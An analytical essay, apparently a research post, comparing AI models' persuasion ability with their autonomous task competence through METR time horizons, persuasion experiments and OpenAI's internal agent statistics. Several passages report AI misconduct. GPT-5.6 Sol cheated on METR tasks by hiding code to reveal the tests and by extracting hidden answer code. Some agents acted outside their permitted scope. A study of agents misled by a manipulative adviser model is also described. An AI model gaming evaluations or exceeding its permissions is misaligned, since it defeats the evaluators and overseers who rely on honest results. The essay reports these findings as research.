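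Using slower baseliners would make the same model look more capable. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If METR had timed novices who took three times as long, the horizon would have been five and a half hours without any change in the model. At one doubling every seven months, a factor of three is worth

log₂ 3 × 7 = 11 months

of progress. The choice of baseliner can therefore move the date at which models reach a given horizon by a year or so, but it can't turn a failed attempt into a successful one.

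### People fail at long tasks too

METR's human baseliners completed only about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half. Measured by 50 percent success, o3's time horizon was already slightly longer than theirs in 2025. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that researchers should compare agents with people's measured reliability at each task length, instead of requiring 50 percent success at every length. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that agents would match the baseliners on tasks of any length in roughly 2026 or 2027.

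The post also says METR pays little attention to these human success rates because the baseliners had too little incentive to finish long tasks. Liu and colleagues made the same objection to earlier studies of persuasion. A professional who gives up after six hours on an unfamiliar problem might well have finished it for an employer. The low human success rates are therefore weak evidence that agents are as good as professionals, but a good reason not to treat 100 percent as the human standard.

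Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with the problem of incentives by offering prizes and paid preparation. Doing the same for long tasks would be much more expensive. They collected about 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes each for each group of human persuaders, or around 230 hours per group. That would be enough time for only 29 attempts at an eight-hour job. Because each persuasion trial is short, both strong human comparisons and feedback take less time and money to collect.

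### Should agents work at human speed?

The speed limit removed the persuaders' lead over the best people, but METR doesn't impose one on agents. An agent gets the same credit for a task whether it finishes in 20 minutes or two days, so a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the agent worked for eight hours.

Agents in these tests therefore already work at full speed, like the unrestricted models in the persuasion experiments, but they gain less from it. In a conversation, the listener's patience limits the time available, so a faster persuader can fit in more information. On a programming job, working faster mostly means finishing sooner. Speed improves the chance of success only if the agent uses the time it saves to test its work or try another approach, but the agents of 2023 to 2025 often failed to notice their mistakes.

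Holding agents to human speed and deadlines could only lower their success rates or leave them unchanged. An agent that normally runs its tests after every edit might have time to run them only twice. Matching the speeds would make models look worse at both skills. It would narrow the gap between them only if it hurt persuasion more than autonomous competence, which is plausible but untested.

### An average shift and a finished job

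Persuasion studies also define success differently from autonomy studies, as an average shift in opinion rather than a finished task. One result in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues allows a stricter test of persuasion. Among listeners who began by opposing the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to people, depending on the group. By this standard, even the best persuaders available failed more than half the time. Some of the 48 percent might also have changed their answers without hearing any argument, as people in control groups sometimes do.

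An opponent who starts at 5 out of 100 has to change their mind much more to become a supporter than one who starts at 45. Researchers could plot a model's success rate against the listener's starting distance from the midpoint, as METR plots success rate against task length. The distance at which a model wins over half of its listeners would be a kind of persuasion horizon. It would show whether models can move committed opponents or mostly nearly undecided people.

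Another way to put the two skills on one scale is to ask how often the model would beat a person head to head. For persuasion, this means the chance that a model moves one listener further than a person moves another, similar listener. If individual shifts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumed figure), the chance is

P(model wins) = Φ(lead ÷ (20 × √2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a lead of 8.2 points over random laypeople, the model wins 61 percent of the time. Against elite debaters it wins 56 percent. Listeners vary so much that even a clear average advantage is hard to see in a single conversation.

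For an agent, count a win when it finishes a task and the person doesn't, and count half a win when both finish or both fail. If their results are independent, this simplifies to

P(model wins) = 0.5 + (model's success rate − person's success rate) ÷ 2

An agent's apparent advantage over people depends on how hard those people tried. An agent that completes half of its 12-hour tasks would score 65 percent against baseliners who complete a fifth of them, which looks better than any result the persuasive models achieved against people. The same agent would score only 35 percent against professionals with a good incentive, who might complete 80 percent of the tasks.

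### A fairer comparison

A fair test would use the same models and the same kinds of people for both skills. Office tasks would suit it better than programming, because crowd workers can attempt them. Researchers could recruit random crowd workers, the winners of a tournament in each skill, and experienced professionals, with equally generous prizes. The professionals would need time to learn how the simulated company works, as the debaters had time to research their topics. Persuaders could prepare notes and paste from them, as office workers can.

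Each model would take part once at full speed and once at human speed. The researchers would report average progress and complete success for both skills, along with the head-to-head score. They would also check what remained after several months.

If the models beat crowd workers but lost to professionals at both persuasion and autonomous work, the choice of opponents would explain much of the apparent gap between the two skills. The results so far make this pattern unlikely for persuasion, since even coached champion debaters only matched a model that had to slow down. It is less clear how often well-paid people finish a long task when they have a good reason not to give up.

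## How persuasion and autonomy compare in late 2026

In early 2025, leading models finished about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By May 2026, METR's tasks had become too short to measure the best models reliably. Persuasion changed much less over roughly the same period. GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points in early 2025, and the models that beat champion debaters over the following year moved opinions by about 13 points. Autonomous competence may therefore have caught up, at least in some kinds of work.

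### METR's time horizons since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to the set it uses to measure time horizons and removed some flawed ones. The table shows the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last two from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
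| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months:

log₂(720 ÷ 3.5) = 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months

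That is faster than the seven-month doubling that Kwa and colleagues measured from 2019, though they saw a possible acceleration in 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, estimates recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, presumably because spending on it can't then keep growing faster than the total.

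The values also depend on the tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original set, so changing the tasks lengthened the same model's horizon by more than half.

Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists METR's 80 percent horizons on the original tasks as 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80 percent horizon, or about two and a half doublings. METR finds very similar trends at both levels, so at 4.6 months per doubling, models should reach 80 percent reliability on tasks of a given length about 11 months after they first reach 50 percent.

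On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The January values in the table predate it, so the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 could be closer to four and a quarter hours.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that its tasks can't support measurements above 16 hours. A horizon is the task length at which a model's fitted success rate falls to 50 percent. If a model still completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50 percent only beyond the data, and small differences in the results then greatly change the estimate.

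Suppose a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, and the longest tasks available take eight hours. METR's logistic curve would then give these horizons:

| Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 60% | 19 hours |
| 65% | 43 hours |
| 70% | 210 hours |

With 20 eight-hour tasks, each row represents one more success than the row above. METR fits its curve to more than a hundred tasks, so its estimates are steadier than these, but a few results can still shift them substantially when a model passes nearly every task.

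Cheating also made the horizon hard to measure. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the horizon depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. Counting every such attempt as a failure could make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting them all as successes would make it too long.

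METR (2026) used five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Five tasks can show a good deal about how a model works, but they are too few to fit a curve like the one used to estimate time horizons.

### The case that software has caught up

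The strongest evidence that models are no longer better at persuasion than at autonomous work comes from software. Claude Opus 4.6 completes about half of the 12-hour tasks in METR's collection, while METR's professionals complete just over a fifth. The professionals may have had too little incentive to finish, but GPT-4 would still have lost this comparison by a wide margin in 2023.

AI also seems to be speeding up the development of new models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's investigation inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain.

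The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the report confirms a trend that was already visible. He points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks that if the trend continues, AI systems will fully take over their own development in less than a year, although he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

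The investigation is weaker evidence about what models can do alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was advancing research mainly by assisting people and much less through fully autonomous work. A programmer who accepts half of a model's suggestions can work faster even if the model couldn't finish the project alone. METR also warned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't easily judge the conclusion because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

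### Long work without a clear test

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Most jobs draw on earlier conversations and involve other people, and often no program can check whether the result is good. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

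METR's newest results fit this pattern. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Their update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

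The best models are very good at arguing, but the philosophy result suggests that a model can write an argument that changes people's minds without being equally good at telling whether an argument is sound. This fits the experiments on political persuasion, where instructing models to use evidence made them more persuasive and less accurate.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome on one of the projects. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, but we would expect this pattern if models are better at carrying out a plan than at judging whether its results are worth publishing.

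### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures on its own research are more extensive. In September, Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Newer figures in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) show that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of short research tasks alone. The table shows the percentage completed without help.

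| Human working time | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4–8 hours | 13 | 35 |

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's kind of curve through them, the horizons are about

| Success rate | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

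The 50 percent horizon in autumn is less than a seventh of the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. But it had been doubling about every five months, almost as fast as METR's 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon barely grew. It is less certain because it lies far below the shortest tasks in the data, but it matters more to someone who wants to hand over a job without checking on it.

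Naam makes the same point about reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on its own work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted, and that data from Google also show much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. He attributes the gap to the need for automatic scoring, which leads researchers to choose tidy tasks.

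Workplace data can also mislead. OpenAI warns that its staff may give agents different tasks as models improve. If those tasks are harder, the success rates will understate progress. Staff may also avoid giving agents work that seems hopeless, which would make agents look better at the job as a whole than they are.

Agents' success rates vary widely by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring model training and 72 percent when answering technical questions, but only 29 percent when building environments for training and testing models and 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gap, since programs can test at least some of that code. The weakness at building environments could slow progress elsewhere, because agents need these environments to practice long tasks. It also resembles METR's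 finding that models couldn't design a useful test.

Agents can still be valuable at these success rates. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at once, and the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day at customer prices. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's members or 30 percent of its computing power. A failed attempt does little harm to a researcher who can recognize it and throw it away, but it could do much more to someone who relies on the agent to recognize its own failures. Some agents also acted outside their permitted scope during 2026, which took considerable skill but made them less reliable.

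### Testing the same models at more than one skill

To learn whether models that are good at persuasion are also good at office work, it is better to test the same models at both than a different group at each. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, at both solving problems and resisting persuasion. The models worked on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that also contained viruses, choosing the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, and picking the one code change out of four that safely fixed a security flaw. The first two used material from real websites and scams.

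On their own, the models had average success rates between 67 and 74 percent. The researchers then added GPT-5 as an adviser that knew the right answer and sent a suggestion with every move. When it was told to help, most models improved and the average success rate rose to 91 percent. When it was told to mislead, success fell by an average of 41 points. The table shows that fall in each setting and how much of it two remedies recovered.

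| Setting | Misleading advice (points) | With a warning | With separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | −50.0 | +28.3 | +41.7 |
| Online listings | −46.1 | +25.0 | +45.0 |
| Code changes | −25.8 | +0.8 | +22.5 |

One remedy was to warn the agent that the adviser might be manipulative. In the other, a copy of the model that had not seen the adviser's argument estimated how good the suggested action was, and a formula used these estimates to set how far to trust the adviser. Both remedies reduced success by about 16 or 17 points when the advice was good.

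The agents could usually recognize bad advice when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave harmful suggestions an average value of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. They failed mainly because they didn't make this judgment unprompted, much as o1-preview failed to ask questions in the game with three proposals. Robinson and colleagues suggest that preference training may have made models too trusting by rewarding them for satisfying requests. If so, that training would directly weaken autonomous work, because an agent on the open web will meet people who want to mislead it. This is only a possibility, because the researchers did not test models from before and after preference training.

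Skill at the tasks only weakly predicted resistance to misleading advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and setting, success without an adviser had a correlation of 0.28 with success under misleading advice, which explains about 8 percent of the variation. But a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the two skills could be unrelated or fairly closely related. The website setting had only four tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

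The researchers also tested the models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The models' success without advice varied more here, and misleading advice lowered it by an average of 20 points. Two of the six models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-27B, did not get worse. But in the website setting, misleading advice cut Claude Opus 4.8's success by 75 points, so resistance to persuasion seems to depend a great deal on the task.

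*AREG* (Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim) compares persuading with resisting persuasion, using a game in which one model tries to get money out of another over several turns. Models that were good at extracting money were only slightly more likely to be good at keeping it, with a rank correlation of 0.33. Most models were better at keeping money than at extracting it. Persuaders did better with a series of small requests than with one large one, so success may have required some planning.

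These results suggest that solving, persuading and resisting are only loosely related, but the studies used different tasks, and neither compares solving with persuading. The closest evidence on that comparison is still the three-proposal game of Moore and colleagues, in which o3 persuaded people but failed against the bot when o3 had to ask questions first.

A direct test would have each model both argue with people and complete agent tasks. Researchers would need about 29 models, more than these studies usually include, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The models should preferably come from many developers, since models from the same company share much of their training.

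### Why hours and percentage points can't be compared

The faster growth in autonomous competence doesn't show that persuasion has stalled, because the two are measured on different kinds of scale. Autonomy is measured by the length of task a model can complete, which has doubled every few months and can keep doubling because there is always a longer task. Persuasion is measured by how far listeners shift on a 100-point scale, which limits how often the effect can double, and it has gained a point or two. If a 12-point effect doubled every seven months, it would reach 96 points after 21 months and have almost no room left. The real limit is lower, because most listeners don't start at zero.

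Progress in autonomy looks slower when we express it in percentage points too. With METR's average slope of 0.6, we can calculate how often an agent would finish an eight-hour task:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.6 × log₂(8 ÷ horizon)))

| 50% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14% |
| 2 hours | 23% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 65% |
| 32 hours | 77% |

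The horizon doubles in every row, but success never rises by more than 15 percentage points from one row to the next, and the gains shrink again past eight hours. Progress therefore looks much faster when measured in hours than in percentage points.

We could also express persuasion in hours, by asking how long a person would have to talk to have the same effect as the model. Coached debaters moved listeners by 9.7 points in conversations of about 14 minutes, and the models moved them 4.1 points further. Suppose that doubling the length of a conversation adds one point to a debater's effect. Matching the model would then take

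14 minutes × 2^4.1 = 240 minutes

or four hours. If each doubling added only half a point, it would take 69 hours, and if extra time added nothing, no amount of talking would be enough. Nobody has measured the true rate, so a lead of about four points could correspond to almost any number of hours.

Task length also complicates the comparison. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. By the same rule, persuading 1,000 people in separate nine-minute conversations is a nine-minute task done 1,000 times. The 2025 profile therefore compared nine-minute conversations with jobs that took hours or a full day. Models with horizons of an hour or more would already have completed most nine-minute software tasks, so some of the difference came from task length and would have appeared even if models were equally good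 at persuasion and programming.

The comparison still lacks persuasion tasks that take as long as a large software project. Winning a contract or organizing a local campaign can take weeks. The persuader has to decide whom to approach, remember what each person said and change plans when somebody important objects. Much of that is autonomous work, and a model that wins over strangers in nine minutes might do it badly. Researchers could test this in a simulated organization by giving an agent a simulated month to persuade several people with different concerns to approve a proposal.
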